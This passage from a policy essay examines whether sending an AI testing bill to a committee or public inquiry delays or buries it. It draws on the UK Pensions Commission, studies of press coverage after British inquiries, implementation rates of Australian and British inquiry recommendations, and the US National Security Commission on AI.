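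They worked in two stages. Their first report, in October 2004, set out the evidence so that everyone could agree on the problem before arguing about solutions. It found that 54 percent of private-sector workers had no pension except the state's. Cost was a large part of the reason. Running a pension for a small employer required an annual charge of 1.5 to 2 percent, which took about 30 percent of a saver's eventual pension. Unilever, a large company, ran its scheme for 0.1 percent.

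The commissioners had broadly settled on their recommendations by the summer of 2004, but they used the long timetable to win people over. They held day-long meetings, each with about 300 members of the public. About 80 percent arrived sceptical about raising the state pension age, but participants in the reunion recalled that after going through the alternatives, people had changed their minds by the end of the day.

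In November 2005 the commission proposed automatic enrolment, under which employers put workers into a pension scheme that the workers can choose to leave. Workers would contribute 4 percent, employers 3 percent and the government 1 percent. Employers accepted compulsory contributions, unions accepted later retirement and the Treasury faced the cost of a more generous state pension. Ministers saw the report only after it had gone to the printers, so they could not ask for changes.

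Parliament passed the reforms in two acts, in 2007 and 2008. According to Rutter, Davies and Tetlow in *Lessons for the government's 'revived' Pensions Commission*, the reforms survived two changes of prime minister, and the last employers joined in April 2019. That was more than sixteen years after the government announced the commission. That timetable may suit pensions, but a testing law that took as long would be useless.

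A reader who commented on an Institute for Government article about the commission (2010) thought that six months would have been enough to make the case for reform, and called the deeper analysis "a displacement activity" during a political stalemate. The participants disagreed, though they had reason to be proud of their work. They also said that the report needed powerful supporters, and that at critical times Tony Blair, the prime minister, spent five or six hours a week getting it through. The reforms did not fully solve the problem. The government revived the commission in 2025, and its interim report of May 2026 found that too many people, especially on low and middle incomes, were still saving too little, according to UK Parliament's *Pensions Commission* (2026).

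### A committee on AGI

Some people want a committee on AI for its own sake, with no bill to refer to it. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh proposes that Congress create a Joint Select Committee on AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The proposal is a guest post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is not the group's official position, though most of the staff tentatively agree with it.

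Marsh argues that very few members of Congress understand how AI companies train their models or take seriously the companies' aim of building superintelligence. The relevant existing committees are large and overworked, and the subject spans all their jurisdictions. A small committee drawn from both houses would spend two years investigating what the companies are doing and how the country should prepare. It would focus on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The committee could question company leaders under subpoena, hire its own specialist staff and discuss secret information that members cannot raise on the open floor.

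The committee would mainly produce legislators who understand the subject before they have to make decisions about it. Marsh also wants people with differing views to have access to information about AGI, because a president or company that alone had this information could use it to gain power. The committee is less likely to displace other action because other measures would not have to wait for it. For example, Marsh wants the government to start work immediately on a registry of AI chips.

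Such a committee would differ from the advisory commissions that Tama studied:

| | Legislative select committee | Advisory commission |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Sitting legislators | At least one private citizen, often with former or serving officials |
| Access to evidence | Can have the power to demand documents and testimony | Often depends on cooperation |
| Route into law | Members can introduce bills and vote on them | Members have to persuade the government or legislature |
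| Common weakness | Party conflict | No power over what happens to the report |

The differences are a matter of degree. Wright lists the 9/11 Commission among six congressional commissions with strong investigative powers. The power to demand evidence is valuable in AI because companies keep much of their work secret, but it does not help members agree on what to do. Marsh's committee would resemble the joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks more than the commission that followed it. Obama's commission on the national debt had a similar problem. Twelve of its 18 members sat in Congress, and only 11 supported the final proposals.

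Including sitting politicians can also help. The Solarium commission combined four members of Congress with four people from the executive branch and six from outside government, and its staff thought that having subcommittee chairmen on the commission made the big difference. Cybersecurity had no fixed party positions at the time. A mixed commission with the power to demand evidence might also suit AI, but only if Congress created it before the parties took sides.

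### Whether the crisis does the work

Tama compared commissions with one another, not crises that led to a commission with similar crises that did not, so we cannot tell from his figures how much reform would have happened anyway. After a disaster, politicians want to change something, and most of what commissions recommend has already been proposed. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government new counterterrorism powers, within two months of September 11 and without a commission to propose it.

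Tama's interviews suggest that a commission can influence which reform a president chooses once a scandal has made him want one. In 2004 Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission, mainly to calm a row over the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. After it reported, he ordered a reorganisation of the FBI's national security work, which the bureau's director opposed. A senior FBI official, who had no reason to flatter the commission, told Tama that the change happened because the report had prompted Bush to press for it. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama adds that presidents can use commissions to assert their power over government agencies.

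This helps less with AI. A president can order the FBI to reorganise, but cannot order Congress to pass a testing law. Tama also thinks security reforms are easier because they seldom affect most people's standard of living directly, and *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, the book's statistical chapter, acknowledges that the focus on security may limit how far the findings generalise. After a terrorist attack, everyone knows what the commission is supposed to prevent, but members of an AI committee might disagree about whether there is a serious danger. Companies that stood to lose money would also lobby them throughout.

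For a testing bill proposed before any disaster, the 31 percent rate for agenda commissions is therefore a better starting point than the 56 percent rate for crisis commissions, and it may well be too high. Partial adoption could mean voluntary tests, which would defeat the bill's main purpose. A low rate may still be better than the bill's chances without a committee. If supporters think the bill has a 5 percent chance in the current session and a 20 percent chance after a committee has worked on it, they should welcome the committee unless the delay would do serious harm. If they already have a 60 percent chance of winning the vote, they should insist that it be held.

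## Whether appointing an inquiry makes public attention fade

Delay harms a bill more if people lose interest while they wait. The strict version of the long grass claim is that appointing an inquiry itself makes them lose interest. The most direct test is still Sulitzeanu-Kenan's 2007 study, which compared events that led to an inquiry with similar events that did not.

### How the comparison worked

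The study followed press coverage of 40 British disasters, scandals and policy failures between 1984 and 2003. Ministers appointed a public inquiry into 18 of them, including the King's Cross fire, the Hillsborough football disaster and the shooting at Dunblane Primary School. The other 22, including the Lockerbie bombing and the collapse of Barings Bank, had no such inquiry at the time, although newspapers had reported calls for one.

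Sulitzeanu-Kenan measured media salience by counting the articles about each event in two broadsheet newspapers and averaging the two counts. The count excluded articles that mentioned an event only in passing, such as the many football reports that referred to Hillsborough. A score that also accounted for each article's length and the page it appeared on was almost perfectly correlated with the simple count.

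The obvious method would be to compare coverage before and after each appointment, but ministers act too quickly for that. They appointed eight of the 18 inquiries within a day of the event, and the average delay was less than four days. Sulitzeanu-Kenan therefore tracked every event for eight weeks, in four two-week periods, and compared how fast coverage fell with and without an inquiry. In symbols, the model is:

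*M = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃PT*

*M* is the amount of coverage, *T* is the period, and *P* is 1 if ministers appointed an inquiry and 0 if they did not. Coverage of an event changes by β₁ each period without an inquiry and by β₁ + β₃ with one. If coverage fell by 10 articles a period without an inquiry and by 14 with one, β₃ would be −4.

If the long grass claim is true, β₃, the interaction of time and appointment, should be negative. The other two effects can't test the claim, because a negative β₁ would show only that newspapers move on to other stories, and a positive β₂ would show only that ministers appoint inquiries into bigger stories.

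### Coverage fell just as fast without an inquiry

Coverage of both groups dropped steeply for two or three weeks, then more slowly. The effect of time was very strong (F = 45.23, p < .001). F compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, and is usually near 1 when the factor has no effect.

The interaction was not significant (F = 1.503, p = .229). If inquiries made no difference, samples like this one would still show a gap at least this large about 23 percent of the time. Comparing each fortnight with the next showed no significant difference either. Public demand for an inquiry before ministers appointed it also did not seem to matter, though only five of the 18 inquiries had been publicly demanded.

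### Why the biggest stories seem to be buried

In an early version of the analysis, coverage appeared to fall faster after an inquiry, but only between the first and second fortnights. The events with inquiries had started with far more coverage than the events without. This difference could produce a false result, as some invented figures show.

| Event | Inquiry? | Articles in first fortnight | Articles in second fortnight | Fall |
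|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail crash | Yes | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Prison escape | No | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Factory fire | No | 90 | 15 | 75 |

Coverage of the rail crash fell by as many articles as coverage of the factory fire, although only the crash had an inquiry. The crash was a bigger story than the prison escape, so it had more coverage to lose. Comparing only those two events would wrongly attribute a loss of 60 articles to the inquiry.

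Sulitzeanu-Kenan dealt with this by choosing, for each year, the most heavily covered events that had not led to an inquiry. The apparent effect then vanished. Across all 40 events, initial coverage correlated very strongly with the size of the early fall (r = .923, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Part of that correlation is automatic, because the early fall is the initial coverage minus the coverage two weeks later. The correlation would be exactly 1 if every story dropped to 15 articles, or if every story lost 80 percent of its coverage. It therefore can't confirm Sulitzeanu-Kenan's suggestion that the press has a roughly fixed attention span of two to three weeks. In either case, though, the biggest stories lose the most articles, which is enough to explain the false result.

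It may also explain why so many people believe that appointing an inquiry makes public attention fade. Ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the biggest stories, so observers see attention drop suddenly after an appointment, and they seldom check whether it also dropped for equally big stories without an inquiry.

### How much 40 events can show

Even after matching, events with an inquiry began with an average of 56.0 articles per newspaper per week, compared with 35.7 for the others. This difference should have made the study overestimate how much inquiries reduce coverage, so it does not explain why the study found no effect.

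The small sample is a bigger problem. The events with inquiries started with 57 percent more coverage, and even that gap was not statistically significant (p = .122). When coverage varies this much between events, a study of 40 events could easily miss a moderate effect. The result is good evidence that inquiries don't make stories vanish, but an inquiry might still speed up the decline in coverage a little.

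The government held an internal inquiry into at least one of the study's 22 comparison events without a public inquiry, the 1991 escape from Brixton Prison. If internal inquiries also reduce press coverage, the study would understate the effect of appointing a public inquiry.

Eight weeks is also short, about 6 percent of the average length of a British public inquiry. Coverage might fall further in the quiet months while an inquiry gathers documents, or rise when witnesses appear. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 works, cites the scholar Stutz, who doubted that a government could bury an issue whose hearings led the news.

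Press coverage is also only a rough guide to what the public cares about. Sulitzeanu-Kenan used it because pollsters seldom ask about a particular scandal more than once. Tabloid coverage of 20 of the events rose and fell broadly in line with broadsheet coverage, so the choice of newspapers probably matters little. But the data end in 2003, before social media let campaigners keep an issue in public view without newspapers.

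### Whether an appointment changes opinion

An inquiry might make people blame the minister less even if they go on reading about the scandal. *If they get it right*, the 2006 paper mentioned earlier, tested this with two online experiments in July 2004. All participants read an invented news story about a drug called Nerpo, which regulators had approved and then been slow to withdraw. Sulitzeanu-Kenan based the story on a real 1980s scandal over an arthritis drug and changed the details so that people would not recognise it.

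In the first experiment, 237 people read the story, and one of the two groups also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. Both groups then rated how responsible the minister, the department and the drug safety agency were, and whether the people in charge should resign. The appointment made no detectable difference to how much they blamed the minister (p = .95). On a ten-point scale, the average responsibility rating across both groups was 6.05 for the minister, 7.11 for the department and 8.05 for the agency.

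The second experiment tested the effect of the report. Four groups read either a favourable or a critical verdict on the department's conduct. Each verdict had the same wording whether it was attributed to the judge's inquiry or to a politician. People then rated how biased the verdict was, and the paper reversed these ratings to get a credibility score.

| Verdict on the department | Credibility if from the inquiry | Credibility if from a politician |
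|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 4.13 | 3.85 (the minister) |
| Critical | 6.22 | 3.77 (the opposition leader) |

The judge was much more credible than a politician when criticising the department, but hardly more credible when clearing it. Critical verdicts also led people to hold officials more responsible, with an average of 7.69 compared with 6.97 after a favourable one. This effect was about the same whether the verdict came from the judge or a politician. Appointing a respected judge may therefore not protect the government as much as a minister hopes.

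The Hutton inquiry, which investigated the death of the British government weapons scientist David Kelly, followed a similar pattern. Commentators praised Lord Hutton's independence until his report came out in January 2004, broadly favourable to the government. In a YouGov poll that month, 55 percent called the report a whitewash and 26 percent thought it balanced. In the same poll, 54 percent wanted another judge-led inquiry, this time into the Iraq war itself, so the public had not lost interest after the first.

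The participants did not represent Britain's population, since 64 percent were women and hardly any were over 65, but weighting the answers by sex and voting intention did not change the main results. A greater weakness is that the experiments used only one story. Most readers thought the critical verdict was more accurate, but they might have believed a favourable report in a story where the department seemed to have done nothing wrong.

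The experiments measured opinion a few minutes after people read the story, so they can't show whether anyone lost interest later. *If they get it right* suggests how an inquiry might quieten a row. Opponents and journalists may agree to a pause because they expect the report to prove them right, and the government gains time whatever the report concludes. The 2007 study found no sign that newspapers pause in this way. Politicians and campaigners might still do so, but nobody counted their speeches to check.

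### Later studies

Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, studied two scandals over school-leaving exams. In Scotland in 2000, results were missing or incomplete for thousands of pupils. In England two years later, critics accused exam boards of manipulating grades. The researchers took newspaper stories from the first 100 days or so after each set of results and scored them for how harshly they treated those in charge. They then estimated how each of a minister's actions affected the next day's total score.

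The Scottish minister announced an inquiry and promised to fix the problem, but this had no detectable effect on the score the next day. In England, the score rose by about 29 points after the education minister refused an independent inquiry. Two days later she agreed to one and promised remedies, and the score fell by 38 points.

The promised remedies may have caused this fall, which otherwise looks like evidence for the long grass claim. An even larger fall, of 44 points, came two days later, when the minister denied interfering and blamed the exam regulator without announcing another inquiry. The researchers concluded that setting up an inquiry had little short-term effect in either country. They warned that neither inquiry was fully independent and led by a judge, and that such an inquiry might have had more influence. Press criticism also increased again later, when newspapers reported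 on inquiries and parliamentary hearings.

Evidence from other countries is less direct. In *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, Hood, Jennings and Copeland applied a similar method to scandals involving four heads of government. A special prosecutor investigated Bill Clinton in the United States, and judicial inquiries examined payments linked to Bertie Ahern in Ireland and Jean Chrétien's government in Canada. The fourth scandal, over a £1 million donation to Tony Blair's party from the head of Formula 1 motor racing, had no formal inquiry.

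Blair's scandal was over within a month, while the Irish and Canadian ones dropped out of the news and returned to the front pages several times. In Ireland the inquiry itself kept producing new allegations until Ahern announced his resignation. This pattern is the opposite of what the long grass claim predicts, but four cases are too few to show much. Blair was also newly elected and popular, and the scandals that led to inquiries may have been more serious. The researchers did not separate the effect of appointing an inquiry from the effects of the leaders' other actions. No study appears to have repeated the 2007 comparison outside Britain.

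### From disasters to an AI bill

All this research concerns scandals and failures that had already happened. Sulitzeanu-Kenan deliberately left out advisory bodies such as Lord Donaldson's inquiry after the Braer oil tanker disaster of 1993, which looked at how to prevent future pollution and not at what had caused the accident. A committee on AI testing would have a similar task to Donaldson's. *The politics of policy inquiry commissions* (Hesstvedt and Christiansen, 2021) covers policy commissions in Denmark and Norway from 1971 to 2017, but it examines when governments appoint them, not what happens to public attention afterwards.

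*Understanding issue salience, social inequality and the (non) appointment of UK public inquiries* (Thomas and Cooper, 2020) suggests that an issue attracts attention when people can identify with the victims, the failings are easy to see and someone seems to be to blame. A bill to prevent a future AI accident meets none of these conditions, so it may have little coverage for a committee to reduce, and announcing a committee might even increase its coverage.

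The risk is greater for a bill that is in the news because of an upcoming vote. After a rail crash, journalists can keep reporting its causes and consequences even if ministers appoint an inquiry. But if a government refers a bill to a committee and postpones the vote, journalists lose the event they were planning to cover. Coverage could then fall faster than it did in the 2007 study, though nobody seems to have tested this.

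The 2007 study addresses only one of the four meanings of shelving, the loss of media attention. It does not examine whether inquiries delay decisions, displace rival proposals or produce recommendations that governments do not carry out. All three could happen without affecting the number of newspaper articles.

A government can also use delay to take advantage of the ordinary loss of interest that the study did find. Suppose legislators plan to vote on a testing bill two weeks after an AI system causes a serious accident, and ministers persuade them to wait six months for a review. Newspapers would probably lose interest just as quickly without the review, but the vote would now come after they had lost it. Supporters who agree to wait would be wise to insist on a fixed date for the vote, which would at least give journalists a reason to return to the subject.

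## Whether governments carry out what committees recommend

Researchers usually track what governments do with a committee's recommendations by calculating an implementation rate, which is the number carried out divided by the number made. For each recommendation, they look for a matching law, budget or official document, then mark the recommendation as done, partly done or not done. Counting newspaper articles cannot show whether a government followed the advice.

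### How one report can score 100 percent or 20 percent

Suppose a committee on AI makes eleven recommendations. One is to pass a law requiring pre-deployment testing, and the other ten are small, such as publishing guidance or holding an annual conference. The government accepts all eleven. Two years later it has finished seven of the small ones and part of an eighth, and has done nothing about the law. Officials had planned three of the seven before the committee met.

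| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| Fully or partly carried out | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Fully carried out | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Fully carried out because of the committee | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| The same, if the law counts for as much as the other ten together | 20 of 100 points | 20% |

All five figures are correct, and a minister would naturally quote the first. The last two are the most useful, but to calculate them someone has to judge what the government would have done anyway and how much each recommendation matters, and the published rates for Australia and Britain don't account for either.

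A low implementation rate can also understate a committee's influence. Stark and Yates, in *Public Inquiries and Policy Design*, point out that a report can shape public debate and give activists something to cite even if the government never carries it out.

### Australian royal commissions

The most careful count comes from Australia, where a royal commission is the most formal kind of inquiry. Stark, Punter and Zarrabi tracked 444 recommendations from six federal inquiries and concluded that governments had not implemented them extensively. They also interviewed people who knew each subject, mostly from outside government, about what the inquiry had changed. The detailed results below come from Knowt's *Royal Commissions in Australia*, study notes on their article.

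| Subject of the inquiry | Recommendations | Carried out, at least partly | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the UN Oil-for-Food Programme | 5 | 5 (100%) | Two new laws with little consequence |
| Horse flu | 38 | 38 (100%) | Better quarantine and biosecurity |
| Collapse of the insurer HIH | 61 | 36 (59%) | Some changes to the auditing and regulation of large companies |
| Construction industry | 212 | 80 (38%) | Significant, including a new regulator |
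| Trade unions | 79 | 30 (38%) | No interviewee would call it significant |
| Home insulation scheme | 49 | 12 (24%) | No interviewee would claim a substantive effect |

Governments carried out 45 percent of the 444 recommendations at least partly (201) and 37 percent fully (166). But the construction inquiry made nearly half of the recommendations. If each inquiry counts equally, the average rate is 60 percent. The horse flu inquiry was not formally a royal commission, and the researchers included it to replace one that had made no recommendations. Without it, the overall rate falls from 45 to 40 percent.

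The rates are a poor guide to what the inquiries achieved. The construction and trade union inquiries had the same rate, but interviewees thought only the construction inquiry had made much difference. The Oil-for-Food inquiry had a rate of 100% but changed very little.

A larger set of inquiries gives a somewhat higher rate. The Parenting Research Centre's *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* (2015) covers 288 recommendations on protecting children, from 67 Australian inquiries. The centre rated 48 percent as fully implemented, 16 percent as partly implemented and 21 percent as not implemented, and could not determine what had happened to the other 14 percent. Excluding those, about 56 percent were fully implemented. Governments said they were still working on or considering 39 percent of the "not implemented" group, so some of these may have been implemented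 later.

The centre relied on documents that governments supplied, which may have made the results look better. It also studied only recommendations that senior staff at a royal commission on child sexual abuse had selected as important. Recommendations about legislation were the most likely to be carried out only partly or not at all, while those about administrative systems did best. A committee that proposed both an AI testing law and a new reporting system for officials could therefore expect more success with the reporting system.

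Stark and Yates give no implementation rate for Canada. They cite two scholars, Johns and Inwood, who find it hard to think of a Canadian policy area that no public inquiry has influenced. The rate could still be low, since an inquiry can influence a policy even if the government does not carry out most of its recommendations.

### British public inquiries

Britain had 27 public inquiries running in December 2025, the most on record, according to *Public inquiries*, a study for the Institute for Government (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025). The average cost of an inquiry rose from £8.2 million in 2005–2014 to £69.4 million in the following ten years. The Covid-19 inquiry had already cost more than £192 million.

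Statutory inquiries that finished in the five years to February 2025 took nearly five years on average, according to the UK's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). That is about twice the average Flinders gives for British public inquiries in general. During the seven-year inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, Britain had five prime ministers and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state.

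The best available figure for implementation is low, at about a fifth. McKee and colleagues report that the Thirlwall Inquiry, set up after a nurse was convicted of murdering babies at a Chester hospital, reviewed 29 inquiries since 1994 and found that public bodies had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations. It is unclear how Thirlwall counted partly adopted recommendations, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the Australian ones.

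Some of the neglected recommendations concerned public safety. After the 1987 King's Cross fire, an inquiry recommended better radio communication between transport and emergency workers. The inquest into the 2005 London bombings noted that nobody had carried this out, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*. A House of Lords committee heard that the Grenfell fire might never have happened if the authorities had made changes recommended after an earlier fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*. Nobody can prove that, but implementation rates don't measure losses of this kind.

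In 2014 a House of Lords committee made 33 recommendations for improving the law on inquiries, and the government accepted 19. Ten years later another Lords committee found that the government had implemented none of them, according to the International Bar Association's *UK parliament report stresses need to implement public inquiry recommendations*. The new committee repeated 26 of the 33 recommendations, one in modified form.

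The government's reply shows why researchers should not count acceptances. The government marked "accept" beside a proposal that ministers should explain to Parliament why they had ignored an official body's call for an inquiry, but then wrote that this was a matter for Parliament and promised only to publish guidance. It said it could not yet commit to changing the law on any of the proposals. The reply also lists two of the 2014 proposals as already implemented, which conflicts with the committee's count of none unless the two were outside the 19 the government originally accepted.

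Few people check what happens after an inquiry. The Inquiries Act does not require the government to respond to recommendations or explain why it rejects them, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded*. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations* reports that the Lords committee thought inquiries were failing "chiefly because when they report there is no obligation on government to act". Parliament's select committees could check this, but an earlier Institute for Government study, reported in IFSEC Global's *Exhaustive public inquiries undermined*, found that they had fully examined only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990. The government has since set up a web page to track recommendations, but by December 2025 the page linked to progress dashboards for only four inquiries.

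### Two reviews that ministers shelved

Independent reviews of policy are closer to what an AI committee would be, but nobody has calculated what share of their recommendations governments carry out. Paxton and Rutter's sample of 66 reviews from 2010 to 2024 shows how long reviews take and who leads them. The most common backgrounds were politics, law and business. The sample doesn't include how many recommendations were carried out, and it leaves out reviews that had not reported by July 2024, including any that ministers abandoned halfway. The search also missed Lord Hutton's well-known commission on public service pensions, because no parliamentary debate about it had the right word in its title. Tracing the recommendations of all 66 reviews would probably give too high a rate, because the sample is biased towards reviews that Parliament debated.

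Andrew Dilnot's lifetime cap on social care costs stalled after it became law, because the 2011 review had not identified a source of funding. If the cap were £50,000, someone who needed £200,000 of care would pay the first £50,000 and the state would pay the rest. Dilnot hoped private insurers would offer policies to cover costs up to the cap, which would be easier to insure than an unlimited bill.

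Paxton and Rutter now describe the review as shelved. Dilnot told them that he still spent between half a day and a day a week campaigning for reform. Naming a tax to pay for the cap might have helped, as the Pensions Commission's package of shared costs did, but it might also have lost the votes needed to pass the cap into law.

Henry Dimbleby's National Food Strategy failed because Michael Gove, the minister who commissioned it, left the department during the three years it took. Paxton and Rutter use the case to warn against long reviews. A faster review might have finished while Gove was still minister, though we don't know whether he would have liked its recommendations any better.

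Proposals sometimes survive a change of minister. Josh MacAlister's 2022 review of children's social care reported to a Conservative government, and a Labour education secretary later took up its proposals. Unlike those of most reviews, its terms of reference required the government to respond formally. MacAlister had also become a Labour MP, which probably helped.

### A standing adviser

The Council for Science and Technology advises the British prime minister on scientific questions that involve several departments. It usually gives its advice in a published letter, and the prime minister now routinely replies. The Government Office for Science's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021) examined three letters sent between 2016 and 2018 to find out why the government had acted on some recommendations and not others.

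The government enacted every recommendation in a letter on regulating new technology and cited the council in the white paper that followed. It enacted three of the four recommendations in a letter on technology for social care. A letter on teaching entrepreneurship had mixed results. These cases don't show how often the government usually enacts recommendations, because the reviewer chose them partly for their different outcomes. A 2016 letter on robotics and AI was also eligible, but the reviewer preferred letters with more specific recommendations and chose the entrepreneurship letter from that year.

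From interviews with 24 people, the review identified eight things that distinguished the successful recommendations:

- the council had enough staff, time and contacts
- it had a clear aim
- it anticipated developments in science and policy
- it built trust with officials
- the recommendation was specific
- officials were able to act on it
- the council followed up after sending the letter
- someone in government took responsibility for carrying it out

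The list is plausible, but it is based on what participants remembered several years later. People in policy jobs were less likely to take part than those who worked for the council or the office that supports it. The interviews may therefore be better evidence of how advisers explain their successes than of why ministers acted.

A standing body has an advantage over a temporary committee because it still exists after giving its advice. The council's chairs can ask a minister to justify a decision that departs from a recommendation.

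### Why recommendations fail

Political scientists have mostly blamed shelving on ministers and senior officials, who can use the machinery of government to block reforms they dislike. They call this the mobilisation of bias. Stark (2020), in *Left on the shelf*, tested this explanation by comparing inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and found that recommendations fail for three reasons that are more ordinary.

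One obstacle to carrying out a recommendation is that the policy may not transfer well from the inquiry's report to the organisation that has to adopt it. As Goodwin and colleagues summarise this point, officials may have to modify the proposal so much that it becomes a different policy. An AI committee that copied its testing rules from the regulation of medicines could have this problem, because developers can change a model much faster than a company can change a drug.

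Governments also hand difficult recommendations to another group to work out the details, which Stark calls policy refinement. This sometimes produces a workable plan, but other proposals get no further. If an AI committee recommended testing "large" models but left a working group to define "large", developers could argue about the definition for years.

Recommendations can also fail because local services lack the staff or money to carry them out. A law requiring AI testing could face the same problem, since it would need people who can run the tests and most national AI safety institutes are small.

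The Australian study, led by Stark, found that political manoeuvring still mattered. According to Knowt, governments used two methods in all four of the inquiries whose recommendations they did not fully carry out. The first was to rewrite the recommendations in the official response to require less. The researchers counted 49 recommendations in the home insulation report, but the government's response listed six "action points", only two of which clearly matched a commission request. After the construction inquiry, the government answered 142 recommendations by saying that a forthcoming bill reflected its response. Only 43 of them ended up in the law.

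The other method was to accept a recommendation and pass it to a body with no duty to act on it. After the HIH inquiry, the federal government passed 29 of the 61 recommendations to regulators, private bodies and state governments. The financial regulator carried out most of its share, but others neglected theirs. The federal government had already described many of these recommendations as implemented.

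Ministers have many chances to do the same in AI policy, because companies hold the models. A government could accept a recommendation for outside testing, ask developers to arrange the testing themselves, and record the recommendation as carried out.

### Terms that make a committee harder to shelve

Legislators who agree to send a testing bill to a committee can ask for conditions in return. No experiment has compared committees with and without these conditions. The best evidence comes from comparing committees that also differed in other ways, and several of the conditions are supported only by the advice of people who have run reviews.

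| Condition | What it might mean for an AI testing bill | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow question | Which models need outside tests, and who should run them? | Research: Tama's statistical tests and the Australian cases |
| A fixed date | A report within nine months | Some research on the length of inquiries; practitioners' advice |
| A senior secretariat | A senior civil servant runs the staff | Practitioners' advice |
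| A named source of money | Developers pay a fee that covers the tests | Individual cases and surveys of officials |
| A duty to respond | Ministers answer each recommendation within 60 days, with reasons | Mostly practitioners' advice |
| Published tracking | An independent monitor reports every six months | One clear success; surveys of officials |

Giving a committee a narrow question is the approach with the best evidence, but it can raise the implementation rate by making the committee less ambitious. The horse flu inquiry did well partly because it made practical recommendations in a small area. IPAA's *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice* reports that Michael Mintrom and colleagues, who studied three Australian royal commissions, also found that changes are easier to implement if they fit existing policy. A compulsory testing law would be a large departure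 from existing policy in most countries. Its supporters should make sure the narrow question includes the law, because otherwise the committee could achieve a high implementation rate by recommending something easier.

Research that Goodwin and colleagues reviewed links whether recommendations are implemented to how long an inquiry lasts and whether it reports to the government that appointed it. McKee and colleagues note that the Bichard inquiry of 2004 took eight months and led to the introduction of criminal record checks. A deadline does not guarantee a short inquiry, though. In its 2025 reply to the Lords, the government agreed that deadlines could be useful but described them as "indicative" and said they might need revising. A committee on AI could reasonably ask for more time whenever a company released an important new model.

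The argument for a senior secretariat is based on what reviewers told Paxton and Rutter about problems with junior staff. The argument makes sense, but the study does not compare reviews that had senior staff with those that did not.

There is somewhat better evidence that money affects whether recommendations are carried out. The Parenting Research Centre surveyed 44 public servants and interviewed 43 people involved in reform, and they named tight budgets and a lack of staff among the main barriers. But governments can still reject a recommendation that comes with a source of money. Both commissioners on Australia's royal commission into aged care proposed a levy to pay for it, and the commission recommended abolishing user charges. The government instead adopted a taskforce's proposals, which led to higher user charges from November 2025, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Why Royal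 Commissions so often fail to deliver reform*. A fee on AI developers would save the Treasury money, but it would give the companies another reason to oppose the bill.

A duty to respond prevents ministers from saying nothing, but the responses to the home insulation and construction inquiries show that an answer can contain very little. The duty would be stronger if ministers had to repeat each recommendation in the committee's own words, say who would carry it out and give a date. Even without a legal duty, an inquiry can embarrass institutions that fail to reply, but only while it is still open. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* describes how the inquiry sends increasingly firm letters, then asks the institution for its reasons and publishes any answer.

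Published tracking can continue after a committee has closed. The Australian government appointed Peter Shergold as an independent expert to check its progress on the horse flu recommendations, and he delivered five reports between 2008 and 2010. All 38 recommendations were eventually carried out, but they were unusually practical, so the monitoring doesn't fully explain the result. British governments have instead promised to report on their own progress on the Covid-19 recommendations every May and November, starting in November 2026.

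Northern Ireland's public auditors have gone further by using their right to enter departments. Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change* reports that one of their biggest difficulties was getting past officials who were "marking their own homework" and finding evidence that a change had happened. Someone monitoring an AI testing scheme would need similar access to developers' records, including test reports and the dates on which outside testers received each model.

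## What happened when AI proposals were sent to committees

Tama and Kirchhoff addressed their memo to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in the annual defence act of 2018 and which closed in October 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led its 15 members. Their duties included examining the risks of using AI in war and the ethical questions this raised, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018). Congress had no AI safety bill close to a vote in 2018, so the commission did not delay one.

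The commissioners sent proposals to Congress as they worked. Legislators put 19 of them into the defence act for 2021, which became law two months before the final report came out, the commission's former spokesperson told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*). Some were military, such as testing recruits' computational thinking, and others funded civilian AI research. After the final report, the commissioners spent six more months trying to get more proposals into the next defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. That act required the Pentagon to report what it was doing about the recommendations and how much it was spending on them, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

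The figure of 19 covers a single law and comes from the commission's own side. Comparing it with the Solarium commission's 58 percent would require counting all the recommendations and checking later laws. A count would also miss the most expensive proposal, which was for the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Congress never came close to that, and the $5 billion that the White House announced for the Genesis Mission in July 2026 is less than a sixth of that year's target.

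The 2021 act allowed the defence secretary to set up another committee, on emerging technology, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The commission mostly asked the government to buy, fund and use more AI, which few companies or officials had reason to resist. Its success is therefore weak evidence that Congress would adopt a committee's proposal to restrict AI developers.

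### A commission that Congress never created

In June 2023, House Democrats Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo and Republican Ken Buck proposed a commission on how to regulate AI. Under their National AI Commission Act, each party would choose 10 of the commission's 20 members. According to *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), from Lieu's office, the commission would propose any urgent rules within six months, recommend binding regulation within a year, and issue a third report a year after that to revise its advice.

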